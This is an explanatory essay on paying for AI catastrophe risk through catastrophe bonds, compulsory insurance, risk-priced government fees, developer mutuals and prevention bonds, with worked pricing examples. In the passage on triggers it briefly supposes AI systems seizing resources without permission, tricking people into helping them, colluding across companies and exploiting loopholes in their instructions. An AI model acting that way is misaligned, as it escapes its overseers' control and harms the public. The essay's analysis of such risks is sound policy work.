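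Each developer would pay investors a base rate plus a surcharge that rises as its score on a Catastrophic Risk Index gets worse. The index, which would work like a credit rating, has not been built yet. Reti expects an industry consortium or standards body to assemble it from the work of new auditing organisations and of groups that already test AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research. To get a score, developers would have to publish measures of risk and let outsiders audit them.

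Reti assumes that investors should expect to lose 2% of their principal a year, and that they will want four to six times that amount on top. The developer's yearly payment, as a share of the cover, is then between

2% + (4 × 2%) = 10% and 2% + (6 × 2%) = 14%

Reti thinks five developers (Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI) might each pay about $10 million a year. Their combined $50 million would buy $357 million of cover if the annual price were 14% of the cover, or $500 million if it were 10%, which Reti rounds to a range of $350 million to $500 million. Reti thinks the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years if regulators required cover, more companies took part and investors became more confident.

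The coupon is 5 to 7 times the expected loss, which looks realistic for a risk that investors understand about as well as cyberattacks. The lowest class of Beazley's December 2025 cyber bond had almost the same expected loss, 2.05%, and a ratio of 5.1. But investors might want a much higher ratio at first. Artemis' *Novelty premium in cyber cat bonds has reduced* reports ratios of 10.5 to 11.3 for two classes that Beazley sold in 2024. At those ratios, a 2% expected loss would mean a coupon of 21 to 23%, and $50 million would buy only about $220 million to $240 million of cover.

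The 2% is only a guess, but insurers could help improve it. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) points out that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and suggests the same exercise for the most severe AI risks.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) considers a catastrophe with about $100 billion in direct damage. Reti's initial bonds would cover at most 0.5% of that, and even the larger market of $5 billion would cover only 5%. Anthropic seems to expect that the worst cases would exceed what private cover of any kind could pay. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO warning on AI catastrophe risk is “a signal”* that the company's prospectus describes potential risks bigger than the insurance industry.

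### Letting developers write their own triggers

Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini (2026) propose "AI risk bonds" for harm from today's AI systems, setting existential risk aside. Each developer would decide which event its bond covers. Generally, the event would be an AI system departing from its stated goals or safety policies and so harming or seriously misleading people. For example, it might exploit a loophole in its instructions, or keep giving confident false answers where accuracy matters. Papyshev and colleagues offer no standard list of events, because they think AI behaviour is so unpredictable that any list would soon be out of date. Independent auditors would rate each bond, and investors would demand a higher yield if they distrusted its terms.

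A small model supports the proposal. An investor puts one unit of money into either a safe asset or an AI bond. The safe asset returns *r*, which is 1.04 if the interest rate is 4%. The bond returns *R* if the trigger does not fire and nothing if it does, and the investor believes the chance of it firing is *F*. The investor's utility, or satisfaction, from ending up with wealth *w* is 1 − e^(−*aw*), where *a* measures aversion to risk. Losing everything gives a utility of zero, so the bond's expected utility is (1 − *F*)(1 − e^(−*aR*)).

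If that were higher than the utility of the safe asset, investors would buy the bond until its return fell. If it were lower, they would sell. The market therefore settles where the two are equal:

(1 − *F*)(1 − e^(−*aR*)) = 1 − e^(−*ar*)

Dividing both sides by 1 − *F*, isolating e^(−*aR*) and taking logarithms gives

*R* = −(1/*a*) ln[1 − (1 − e^(−*ar*)) / (1 − *F*)]

If *a* is 1, *r* is 1.04 and *F* is 2%, *R* is about 1.078, so the bond has to yield 7.8%, 3.8 percentage points more than the safe asset. A risk-neutral investor would accept a yield 2.1 points above the safe asset's.

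*F* comes from the investor's beliefs about the AI system's impact, which is positive if the system does good and negative if it does harm. These beliefs follow a bell-shaped curve, the logistic distribution, with an average of μ and a width that depends on *s*. The trigger fires if the impact is at or below a negative threshold, τ, so

*F* = 1 / (1 + e^((μ − τ)/*s*))

Papyshev and colleagues prove that *R* falls as μ rises, so a developer pays less if investors think its system does more good on average. They also prove that *R* rises with *s* if and only if τ is below μ. So as long as investors expect the average outcome to be better than the one that triggers a payout, a developer pays less when investors are more certain about how its system will behave. They conclude that the bonds would reward both safety work and disclosure.

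The formulas give these yields when *a* is 1 and the safe interest rate is 4%:

| Case | μ | *s* | τ | Perceived chance of a payout | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 1 | −3 | 1.8% | 7.4% |
| Safer system | 2 | 1 | −3 | 0.7% | 5.2% |
| Less predictable system | 1 | 1.25 | −3 | 3.9% | 11.7% |
| Predictable but worse system | 0 | 1 | −3 | 4.7% | 13.5% |
| Trigger that is harder to meet | 1 | 1 | −4 | 0.7% | 5.2% |

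Making the trigger harder to meet lowers the yield exactly as much as making the system safer, because *F* depends only on the gap between μ and τ. This is a serious problem if developers write their own triggers. Papyshev and colleagues expect investors to penalize a trigger that is too narrow, but investors lose money when a trigger fires, so they should prefer one that rarely does. Only future victims have a reason to object, and they have no say in the sale. The World Bank's pandemic bonds showed how many conditions a contract can require a disaster to meet before it pays out. A regulator could set minimum terms, but it would then have to decide which events matter, a task Papyshev and colleagues hoped to avoid.

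Disclosure can also raise the yield. The second proposition assumes that new information makes investors more certain without changing the average outcome they expect. Suppose a developer with the less predictable system in the table publishes its safety tests. Investors become more certain, so *s* falls to 1, but the results are worse than they expected, so μ falls to 0, and the yield rises from 11.7% to 13.5%. A developer that foresaw this would save money by keeping the tests secret, unless investors took silence as a bad sign.

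The model also takes investors' beliefs as given. If they put the chance of a payout at 2% when it is really 10%, the bond still yields 7.8%. The model can show that yields follow beliefs about danger, but not that those beliefs are right. Outsiders also could not easily infer the beliefs from the yield. If an AI bond yielded 12 points more than the safe asset, it could mean that investors see a 2% chance of a payout and have an *a* of about 2.5, or that they see a chance of nearly 6% and have an *a* of 1.

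### Deciding what an AI caused

Reti considers three kinds of trigger. A bond could pay when a court awards damages against the developer, which would be accurate but slow. It could pay after a measurable event, such as an AI gaining control of more than a certain amount of resources without permission. That would be quick, but somebody would have to choose an event that reliably indicates a catastrophe. Or it could pay when losses from AI across the industry pass a set level. Nobody would need to prove which company was responsible, but each developer would gain less from its own precautions.

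Suppose five developers share $500 million of cover equally, and the coupon is six times the expected loss. One of them finds a safeguard that cuts the yearly expected loss on the bond by 0.2 percentage points. The total premium falls by $6 million, but that developer saves only $1.2 million. Reti would correct for this by charging each developer according to its own index score.

For the near future, Reti favours a design in which a measured event would move the money into escrow and a court would then confirm liability before anyone received it. The main benefit of escrow is that investors could not take back their principal if the bond matured during a long lawsuit. It would speed up payment less than it seems to, because a catastrophe bond's money is already in a separate fund and victims would still have to wait for the verdict.

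A reader of AI Frontiers thought that Reti had passed over the hardest part, deciding which losses to attribute to AI. Somebody still has to decide this, even though the industry-wide trigger avoids the question of which company is to blame. If an AI controls a fund through a person who follows its instructions, the money may legally belong to that person. An AI might trick somebody into helping it, or find a willing accomplice. AIs from several companies might act together, or a person might release a biological weapon that an AI had helped to obtain.

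Cyber insurers have had a similar problem. An executive at CyberCube told Artemis that outages were the only clear use for measured triggers in cyber bonds. For malicious software and large data losses, there was no reporting system that both sides would accept. An AI bond could copy the outage trigger and pay when a major AI service was down for a day. That would help businesses that depend on the service, but the bond wouldn't pay if an AI did enormous damage while the service was working normally.

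In *AI Governance through Markets*, Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) expect that AI incidents large enough to affect all of society may create a market for catastrophe bonds. But they warn about basis risk, citing CrowdStrike, a security company whose faulty update crashed millions of computers in July 2024. A bond tied to cloud outages might have paid nothing for such losses, because the customers' own computers had failed.

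Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* that no such market has formed because the trigger is missing. Their main concern is a fault in one widely used AI model that causes losses at thousands of companies on the same day. This is a realistic danger because, according to Trout and colleagues, three providers supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments. A hurricane's strength can be measured, and stronger hurricanes generally do more damage, but Leung and colleagues see no comparable scale for a faulty model. The provider might shut it down for a week with little insured loss, or leave it running while it gave bad medical advice for months.

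### Whether the premium would change anything

The premiums in Reti's example are very small relative to the companies' revenue. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's November report on its securities filing. At that rate, Anthropic takes in $10 million in less than 80 minutes. On $100 million of cover, Reti's lowest and highest coupons differ by $4 million a year, or about half an hour of Anthropic's revenue.

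Even a small premium could give developers a reason to take cheap precautions, but the savings would not cover the cost of expensive ones. Suppose a developer pays a 12% coupon, the middle of Reti's range, on $100 million of cover, and a new safeguard would cut the expected loss from 2% to 1%. If the coupon fell in proportion, the developer would save $6 million a year. If the same safeguard halved a 2% yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster, it would prevent an average of $1 billion of damage a year. If it cost $50 million a year, it would be an excellent investment for society, but the bond would not persuade the developer to buy it.

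More cover would strengthen the incentive. The developer would need about $17 billion of cover at the same prices to save the full $1 billion. That is less than the $100 billion of damage because investors charge six times the expected loss, so each safety improvement reduces the premium by six times the reduction in expected payouts. But $17 billion is more than 13 times the value of all public cyber bonds at the end of 2025, and it would cover only one company.

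If the index did not reflect the safeguard, the developer would save nothing. The developer might even be less careful than it would have been without a bond, because investors would pay up to $100 million of the damages. The proposal therefore depends on the index measuring safety, rather than only the quality of a developer's paperwork.

Papyshev and colleagues acknowledge this about their own design. Their auditors would certify that a developer follows the best available practices for understanding and managing an AI system's risks, rather than predict what the system will do. A company with a dangerous model but excellent procedures could therefore get a better rating than one with a safer model but poor records. Papyshev and colleagues would have a neutral body assign auditors in rotation, ban auditors from selling advice to the companies they audit, and have other experts check a random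 sample of their reports. These rules would make auditors more independent, but they could still lack a good test of how dangerous a model is.

Tests of the AI models would be better evidence than documents. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers use such tests to set prices, including ones in which experts deliberately try to make a system misbehave. But the results would quickly go out of date. Trout and colleagues say the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months. If that continued through a three-year bond, the tasks would become about 500 times longer. Reti's surcharge could change whenever a developer released a new model, an advantage over a price fixed at the start.

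It would take decades to find out whether the index worked. Rating agencies can compare their grades with thousands of company defaults. In contrast, if five AI developers each had a 2% yearly chance of a covered disaster, there would be about one disaster every ten years, too few to show whether companies with good scores were safer. The index could be checked sooner against smaller incidents, if those have the same causes as catastrophes.

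Reti hopes that stronger incentives would also reduce the risk of human extinction. Another AI Frontiers reader objected that the worst catastrophes would leave no courts, measurements or industry to settle a bond. Reti's claim does not require a payout after extinction, since developers would pay for poor safety scores in advance. But investors would charge only for covered disasters that people survive, because nobody could use the money after extinction. Safeguards against those disasters might also make extinction less likely. A safeguard that protected only against extinction would not change what investors charge, so the index's designers would have to decide how much it was worth and reward it by rule.

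### What an unsold bond would mean

Reti argues that if investors refused to buy AI bonds at plausible prices, their refusal would suggest that the danger is greater than developers or regulators had assumed. The model of Papyshev and colleagues gives this some support, because in it no yield is high enough to attract investors if *F* is above e^(−*ar*). With a safe interest rate of 4%, that limit is 35% when *a* is 1 but only 7.4% when *a* is 2.5. A failed sale could therefore mean that investors were worried about AI or just that they were cautious. The model exaggerates the problem because it assumes that investors put all their money into one bond. A real fund could put 1% of its money into something very risky if the yield were high enough.

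Investors can demand high returns just because a risk is unfamiliar. According to Artemis, the rating agency AM Best suggests that the ratios on Beazley's and Chubb's cyber bonds may have fallen partly because the two insurers explained their business and models to investors. If an AI developer offered a bond with a vague trigger and refused to show its safety tests, investors could reasonably decline to buy it even if they had no opinion about the chance of a disaster.

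Investors might also avoid these bonds because an AI catastrophe would hurt their other investments. Trout and colleagues note that the leading AI companies account for about three-quarters of the returns on the S&P 500 since ChatGPT appeared. A catastrophe could therefore cost investors both their bond principal and a large part of their share portfolio, so they would want a higher spread even if the bond's terms were clear and the risk familiar.

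Reti suggests that investors could protect themselves by shorting technology shares, but the protection might use up most of the profit. Suppose a fund holds $100 of an AI bond with a 12% spread, and a catastrophe would cut AI share prices by 40%. To recover the lost $100, the fund has to short $250 of shares. If those shares normally return four percentage points a year more than cash, the short position costs the fund $10 of its $12 annual spread. The fund would also lose heavily if AI shares boomed and no catastrophe happened.

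A bond may never reach investors because the developer doesn't want it. Papyshev and colleagues recognise that a developer could set money aside itself, since a bond fully backed by cash does not pool the risks of many companies as ordinary insurance does. They answer that the bond guarantees payment to victims even after a catastrophe that would have bankrupted an insurer. A locked fund of the developer's own money would give victims the same guarantee. Suppose a developer could borrow $100 million at four points above the rate on government debt and hold the money in government debt. The fund would cost $6 million a year, made up of $4 million in net interest and $2 million in expected losses, while the bond would cost $12 million. If a company that can borrow on those terms declined the bond, its decision would not be evidence about its safety.

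The shortage of new cyber bonds in 2026 was also due to a lack of sponsors, according to CyberCube's executive, who told Evans that investors wanted more bonds than insurers were offering. A regulator would have been wrong to read the shortage as a sign of fear about AI-assisted hacking.

### The response from insurance researchers

Trout and colleagues, whose report has contributors from insurers, universities, Anthropic and OpenAI, see a limited role for catastrophe bonds. The bonds can bring in money that the insurance industry does not have, but they are expensive because investors must put up the full amount in advance. In the cyber market, they provide only about 0.5% of cover. Trout and colleagues also doubt that AI bonds would reveal much about the danger, because the bonds are complicated and developers know far more than investors. Somebody would have to assess the risk before the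 sale, so a bond could not replace safety standards, audits or the usual assessment of each customer.

They find more promise in a mutual insurer, which AI developers would own together to cover one another's catastrophic losses. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) makes the case at greater length. The two endorsements are not independent, because Dattani contributed to the earlier report, and he and Trout work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in AI insurance. Their point about cost is still sound, because a mutual would not need to hold the full amount of every member's cover in cash.

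Leung and colleagues compare six ways to deal with a failure that affects many users of one AI model. They expect catastrophe bonds to arrive fifth, ahead only of a government guarantee. Contracts in which AI providers promise to cover some of their customers' legal costs already exist, and customers can reduce the risk by using more than one provider. Leung and colleagues expect insurance pools owned by companies in the same industry to come next, followed by pools among reinsurers. Bonds would come only after enough incidents had occurred to define a trigger and convince people that the danger was real.

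As of early December 2026, no developer is known to have issued or planned an AI catastrophe bond. Most of the discussion among bond investors concerns AI's effects on existing kinds of insurance. *AI to drive catastrophe bond expansion, including into data centre risks* (Willard, 2026) reports on the prospect of covering data centres, expensive buildings that a storm or an earthquake can destroy. In September, the fund manager Luca Albertini discussed how to match investors' money to cyber, AI and data-centre risks (Willard, 2026, *Deploying ILS capital into cyber, AI, data centres requires right fund structures*), but no deal for harm caused by AI followed. CyberCube's executive told Evans that AI might eventually need its own line of insurance, which could create business for bond investors.

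AI harm might first enter this market as an addition to a bond that covers a more familiar risk. Artemis reports that a bond for the insurer AXA XL provides $67.5 million of cover for both hurricanes and terrorism in the United States, with a single limit shared between them. Its investors therefore accepted some risk of deliberate harm alongside a danger they knew well. An insurer that added AI-caused losses to a hurricane or cyber bond in the same way would get some protection sooner than if it waited for a separate AI bond, but outsiders could not tell how much of the spread was for AI risk.

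## Compulsory insurance and government indemnity for AI developers

Developers can choose whether to issue catastrophe bonds, but a government can require them to have insurance before they train large AI models. The usual argument for such a law is that companies have too little reason to avoid harm they could never pay for. Lawyers call such companies judgment-proof, because a court cannot take money they don't have.

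Suppose a developer worth $100 billion has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $10 trillion of harm. That is less than the harm from COVID-19, whose cost to the United States Friedman's *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* puts at an estimated $16 trillion. If the disaster happens, the victims can take everything the developer owns and still recover only 1% of their losses. A safeguard that costs $500 million a year would halve the risk.

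| Average yearly cost | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to everyone | $10 billion | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| Developer's loss if it faces only lawsuits | $100 million | $50 million | $50 million |
| Developer's loss if it also pays a risk-priced fee | $10 billion | $5 billion | $5 billion |

The safeguard prevents ten times as much harm as it costs, but a developer that faces only lawsuits would lose $450 million a year by adopting it. The last row adds an upfront fee equal to the chance of disaster times the $9.9 trillion the developer could not pay. With the fee, adopting the safeguard saves the developer $5 billion. A developer that cannot afford the fee has to take less risk or stop, as intended, but the fee could also end projects that benefit the public much more than the developer.

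All this depends on the risk estimate used to set the fee. If the people who set the fee overlook the safeguard, the developer again saves only $50 million by adopting it. If they notice the safeguard but put the original risk at 0.001% instead of 0.1%, the developer saves about $100 million, a fifth of the safeguard's cost. Errors that large are plausible. Friedman cites the AI researchers' median estimate of 5% for an extinction-level event, which is 13 times the superforecasters' 0.38%, although the two groups answered different questions.

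### What insurers sell and exclude in late 2026

If insurers sold enough cover, their premiums could serve as the fee, but many insurers are now withdrawing cover. Until recently, most business policies did not mention AI, so they covered AI losses by default, which lawyers call "silent AI". *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) explains that in January 2026 the organisation that drafts standard American liability policies introduced an optional exclusion for injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI, including software that writes text or code. Insurers worry that AI can repeat one mistake thousands of times. For example, a faulty AI inspection system could approve an entire production run of defective goods before anybody noticed.

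*The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that more than 60 insurers applied to exclude AI from their policies in 2026 and that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests by April. Because the exclusions are optional, two similar businesses may have very different protection. The head of the insurance broker Marsh warned in October that broad exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

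A few insurers sell AI cover. Leung and colleagues list Munich Re, Armilla and Coalition. Since 2018, Munich Re has insured against AI models becoming less accurate over time. Armilla covers losses from false answers, and Coalition helps customers hit by deepfakes. The list relies on the insurers' public descriptions, so an actual claim could still fail. CSIS puts the limits of these specialist policies at $25 million to $50 million per customer. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover in total, and Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion settlement from its own funds.

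Insurance coverage is weakest for the largest disasters. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) writes that existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure.

### When insurers make their customers safer

Insurance can also make accidents more likely, because people take less care when somebody else will pay, a problem economists call moral hazard. Insurers can counteract it with inspections, safety conditions and lower premiums for careful customers, and Trout asks when these measures outweigh the moral hazard. Studies of pollution insurance suggest that the answer depends partly on the size of the loss. Insurance sometimes made routine pollution worse, but it seems to have reduced catastrophic pollution, such as leaks from underground storage tanks.

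Insurers try hardest when a single policy could cost them a lot. People in the industry told Trout that policies above about $100 million get a disproportionate share of attention. Specialist insurers also tend to do better. American Nuclear Insurers, which covers nuclear plants, employs nuclear engineers, inspects the plants and adjusts premiums based on the findings. It also has no competitors for some of its compulsory cover. This helps because an insurer that pays for safety research in a competitive market may lose its newly safer customers to a cheaper rival.

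Insurers' incentives also depend on liability law. If victims have to prove negligence, an insurer may find it cheaper to hide evidence or keep industry standards low than to prevent accidents. Trout therefore prefers strict liability, under which developers pay for the harm they cause, careless or not. Finally, insurers have to recognize the dangers they are covering. Before September 2001 they had not priced the risk of large terrorist attacks, and many stopped covering terrorism afterwards.

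Trout was surprised to find that judgment-proofness, the inability to pay full damages, was not the main reason AI developers take too little care. A larger problem is the race for market share, which leaves little time for research on rare disasters. Each developer also pays the full cost of its safety research while competitors share the benefits, and young companies tend to be overconfident. Trout doubts that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents.

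That $20 billion is roughly the most that private insurers could cover for one company. Google's parent company, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay that themselves, though some start-ups could not. The conclusion therefore applies to losses far smaller than $10 trillion, which would bankrupt any developer. In the example at the start of this section, $20 billion of insurance would raise the share of the harm that victims could recover from 1% to only 1.2%. The insurance could still help if an insurer with that much at stake insisted on safeguards the developer would otherwise have skipped.

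Nobody would sell that much today. Trout expects that a few insurers might offer up to several hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover at 6 to 10% of the policy limit per year, so a $300 million policy would cost $18 million to $30 million a year. Cyber insurance typically costs 0.05 to 0.5% of the limit. Trout doesn't expect insurers to supply much more than $500 million. These figures are rough because they come from private conversations with insurers about a product that barely existed.

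Trout nevertheless recommends making the leading developers carry at least $2 billion of cover for a short list of named catastrophes. The government would encourage the developers to insure one another, and threaten to make insurance companies provide the cover jointly if the developers did not. Catastrophe bonds like those proposed in AI Frontiers could add another layer of cover. Trout would not let a developer satisfy the law by buying cover from its own subsidiary, as Google and Microsoft could easily do, because a subsidiary is not independent enough to restrain its parent. If the law took effect before anyone offered the cover, it would halt AI development.

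Another problem is that price competition favors the insurer with the lowest estimate of the risk, even if that estimate is too low. *Secondary Risk Markets* gives the example of Alice borrowing a camera worth $1,000. Bob thinks there is a 5% chance that she will break it, and Carol thinks 9%. Alice buys insurance from Bob for $51, and Carol cannot profit from what she considers his mistake. A car insurer that charges too little soon learns this from its losses, but an insurer of rare catastrophes may go decades without a claim.

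The essay proposes requiring Bob to offer side bets on the accident. Carol would buy them until the price reached a compromise of perhaps 7%, and Alice's premium could rise to $70 to match. One reader points out that Carol would then have a small motive to sabotage the camera, because she would gain if it broke. The essay concedes that the scheme fails for extinction, because Carol could never collect.

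### A fee based on a survey of experts

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout 2024) proposes that the government insure AI developers itself and charge them according to the risk. A government agency would first estimate how much damage various disasters would cause. About once a year, it would survey experts on questions such as how likely an AI trained with a given amount of computing power is to cause a particular disaster within a given time. Most respondents would be independent, but the developers would have to take part too. The agency would pay all respondents using the Bayesian Truth Serum, the scoring method described earlier that rewards answers that are more common than respondents predicted.

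The agency would use the results to set fees until the next survey. A developer whose model exceeded a computing threshold would pay a fee for each training run, and the government would pay for the damage if a covered disaster followed. For example, if the survey put the chance of a $10 billion disaster at 1% and that of a $10 trillion disaster at 0.01%, the fee would be $100 million plus $1 billion, or $1.1 billion. The agency could also charge for the risk of extinction, because the developer pays before the model exists. That part of the fee would be a tax on risk rather than insurance, since nobody would be left to make or receive a payment after an extinction.

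Trout recommends that the fee depend on computing power, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. This would discourage large training runs, but two developers training equally large models would pay the same even if one took much better precautions. To reward the more careful one, the survey would need questions about individual developers or specific safeguards.

Developers would have a reason to understate the danger, because doing so would lower their fees. Suppose 100 respondents include five developers, each of which owes a $1 billion fee proportional to the average answer. If one developer says zero and everyone else says 1%, the average falls by a hundredth and that developer saves $10 million. The truth serum would have to pay it more than that to make honesty worthwhile. Trout's alternative is to ignore a developer's own answer when calculating its fee. The developer would then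 gain nothing by understating the danger, but it could exaggerate the danger to raise its rivals' fees.

All five could still agree to say zero, which would save each of them about $40 million. Trout expects such agreements to be unstable, because any developer could raise its rivals' costs by breaking one. Trout would also add heavy fines for collusion and rewards for whistleblowers. But the survey is repeated, so developers could punish a defector the following year. A simpler defence would be to base the fee on the median answer, which five low answers out of 100 would hardly change.

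A mistake that most experts share is more dangerous than collusion, because no fine or whistleblower can correct it. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) compares two 1970s estimates of how often nuclear reactors would have serious accidents. Insurers expected about one in every 400 years of a reactor's operation, which turned out to be roughly right, while a government report estimated one in 20,000. If such an accident cost $10 billion, a fair yearly fee per reactor would be $25 million by the insurers' estimate and $500,000 by the government's. If every expert surveyed had repeated the government's figure, the fee would have been 50 times too low and the truth serum would not have detected the error. The insurers may have done better because they had money at stake, but a single comparison cannot establish that.

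The law professor Gabriel Weil would let courts charge developers extra for near misses instead of using surveys. If a court found that an accident costing $10 million had a 1 in 100,000 chance of becoming a $10 trillion disaster, it could add $100 million in punitive damages. Trout objects that courts would be guessing at these probabilities, that the practice might be unconstitutional, and that developers might gain more by spending on good lawyers than on safety. Weil's approach would also do nothing about disasters that happen without warning.

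### Spending the fees on safety research

Trout would use part of the money to support safety research through quadratic financing, a method of matching private contributions. Developers and research institutions would propose projects, developers would choose which to support, and the government would add enough to bring each project's total to

(√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + … + √*c*ₙ)²

where *c*₁ to *c*ₙ are the individual contributions. If four developers give $1 million each, the project receives $16 million, of which the government pays $12 million. If one developer gives $4 million and nobody else contributes, the formula gives $4 million, so the government adds nothing. The method therefore favours research that many developers find useful.

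Suppose each extra dollar of research would save each of the four developers 30 cents in future fees. None of them would spend a dollar to save 30 cents, although together they would save $1.20. With matching, if all four already contribute equally, an extra dollar from one of them raises the project's funding by about $4. That saves the contributor $1.20, so contributing is worthwhile.

However, a developer could cheat by splitting its $4 million among four companies that it secretly controlled and collecting the $12 million subsidy. Trout acknowledges that the scheme needs protection against this and against developers who agree to fund one another's projects. Another problem is that the fees depend on what experts believe, so developers would gain as much from research that only made their models look safer as from research that reduced the risk.

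### Making the industry insure itself

Friedman would hold the leading developers jointly responsible for catastrophes. If one of them caused more damage than it could pay for, the others would cover the rest, and the riskier ones would pay more. A formula based on figures such as computing power and AI revenue would set each developer's share. Developers would then have a financial reason to watch their rivals and share safety research. But five developers worth $100 billion each could cover at most 5% of a $10 trillion loss.

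A mutual insurer, which its customers own, would collect premiums in advance. Trout describes one in which AI developers pay according to their activity and the risks they take, and no single developer controls the board. It could set safety standards, inspect its members and pay for research that benefits all of them. American law already exempts insurers from many antitrust rules, though the mutual could not arbitrarily exclude a competitor. Nuclear companies have such a mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, and power companies sometimes lend engineers to the industry's own safety programmes. Trout suggests that AI companies could likewise lend engineers to their mutual, since few insurers understand the technology as well as the developers do.

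Both arrangements depend on developers staying solvent when one of them causes a disaster. An AI catastrophe might reduce the value of every AI company at once, so developers worth $500 billion beforehand might have much less to pay with afterwards. Premiums that the mutual had already collected and invested outside the AI industry would be safer.

Under the Price–Anderson Act, as Trout and colleagues describe it, ordinary insurers cover about the first $500 million of damage from a nuclear accident, nuclear companies collectively cover about the next $13 billion, and the government is responsible for anything above that. This arrangement encouraged private insurers to enter a market they had been avoiding, and the programme has earned the government a modest profit. By contrast, Trout and colleagues regard the federal terrorism insurance programme as a subsidy, and cite evidence that it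 has made policyholders less careful.

According to Trout, serious safety incidents at nuclear plants have fallen by more than a factor of ten under this system, and insurers deserve much of the credit. But government inspectors also supervised these plants, so the insurers' contribution is hard to isolate. The government's own fee probably contributed little. Trout points out that it depended only on a plant's maximum power output, so operators couldn't reduce it by running a plant more carefully.

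CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a similar scheme for AI, mainly because a lack of insurance could slow the technology's adoption. Layers of the same size would cover only 0.14% of a $10 trillion loss, leaving the government to bear almost all of it. Charging nothing for that protection, or charging every developer the same, would subsidise the most dangerous projects. Adding a fee like Trout's would reduce the subsidy but make AI more expensive to develop.

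### Paying people before they die

Insurance against human extinction would be almost free in a competitive market, because the insurer would never have to pay a claim. In *Apocalypse insurance and the hardline libertarian take on AI*, the AI researcher Nate Soares argues that developers should therefore pay people in advance for endangering their lives. He compares this to airlines, which could in principle pay everyone under their routes a small sum for the tiny risk of a plane crashing into their house. That would give the airlines a reason to build safer planes. A fixed fee would give an AI developer the same incentive whether the money went to the public or, as Trout suggests, to research.

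Soares does not think the world could organise such payments, and he would rather governments shut down advanced AI development for now. He argues that even people who dislike government intervention should object when a company risks their lives without paying for it.

One reader estimated what AI companies would have to pay, based on the superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction by 2100. If the world is valued at 20 years of global economic output and the payments are spread over 77 years, all AI companies together would pay about $100 billion a year, or roughly $12 per person on Earth. The reader notes that this leaves out the value of human life. Somebody who would accept $100 for a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, which values their life at $10 million, would want about $490 a year for the same risk of extinction. With the AI researchers' estimate of 5%, all these payments would be about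 13 times as high.

The same reader worried that unaffordable payments would rule out a project that carried this small risk of extinction but would almost certainly lead to a utopia. Soares would let developers pay partly with a share of the wealth their technology creates, but the reader objected that a developer that had planned to keep 10% of the universe could offer to keep 9% instead. On paper, the 1% it gave up would be worth far more than $100 billion, yet the developer would have paid nothing and would have no reason to be more careful.

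Some people might refuse any price. Another reader would accept a 16% chance of death for $1 million, but would refuse any amount once rich enough. If everyone on Earth had to consent, one such refusal would stop the project. A government could instead set the compensation itself, as it does when it takes land for a road, but the price would then reflect officials' opinion of the danger rather than what the people at risk would accept. A third reader feared that lawmakers with this power would also use it against harmless activities, since they could penalise people for damage that had not happened.

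## Raising money for prevention

Insurance and catastrophe bonds pay out after a disaster, too late to prevent it. Investors in a catastrophe bond have a reason to prevent the disaster, but a weak one if they each own a small part of the bond. Suppose a $1 billion bond has a 2% yearly chance of total loss, and a safeguard costing $5 million a year would cut that to 1%. The safeguard would save the holders $10 million a year on average, so somebody who owned the whole bond would pay for it. Somebody who owned 1% would gain only $100,000 a year and would rather let the others pay. If all the holders think this way, nobody builds the safeguard.

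Economists call this the free-rider problem, and it is worse outside the bond market. If the disaster would cause $100 billion of damage, the safeguard prevents $1 billion of damage a year on average, mostly to people who own no bonds. To pay for prevention, someone must collect money from those people, or from a government or donor acting for them, before the disaster happens.

### Vaccine bonds

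Governments have raised money for vaccines since 2006 through the International Finance Facility for Immunisation (IFFIm), a British charity. They sign binding promises to pay it over many years. IFFIm sells bonds backed by those promises and passes the money to Gavi, an alliance that funds vaccination in poorer countries. It repays the investors as the governments pay.

By April 2026, IFFIm had raised $11.3 billion by selling bonds backed by about $9.7 billion in pledges from 11 governments, payable through 2037 (IFFIm, 2026). Gavi's *IFFIm Board Chair Report* (2026) puts the amount delivered to vaccination programmes at $6.6 billion, about 17% of Gavi's funding. This is much less than IFFIm raised because it uses some of the proceeds to repay older bonds and pay interest, and keeps a year's debt payments in reserve.

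Taxpayers in the donor countries pay for the bonds, since IFFIm uses their governments' grants to cover principal and interest. Investors take little risk. In April 2026 they placed $3.8 billion of orders for a $1 billion five-year bond that paid 4%, only 0.158 percentage points more than US government debt. They receive the same amount whether or not the vaccines work, so the bonds give them no reason to improve the programme. The main benefit is earlier vaccination. IFFIm estimates that it helped vaccinate 233 million additional children, 142 million of them much earlier than otherwise possible.

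A similar facility could pay for AI safety research. If governments promised $1 billion a year for 20 years and the facility could borrow at 4%, it would have about $13.6 billion to spend immediately. Vaccine bonds already fund some prevention of this kind. About 5% of IFFIm's money, or $330 million, went to CEPI, a coalition that develops vaccines against epidemics. Borrowing makes promises easier for governments to sign because they pay most of the money later, but each government would still be tempted to free-ride on the others' promises.

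### A bank that charges future generations

Future generations would gain a great deal from prevention and cannot vote against paying for it. *A World Climate Bank* (Broome and Foley, 2015) proposes an international bank that would sell bonds lasting up to 300 years. The money would pay for clean energy and compensate people who lose from the change, including owners of coal and oil reserves. A carbon tax, or a fixed share of national tax revenues, would cover the interest.

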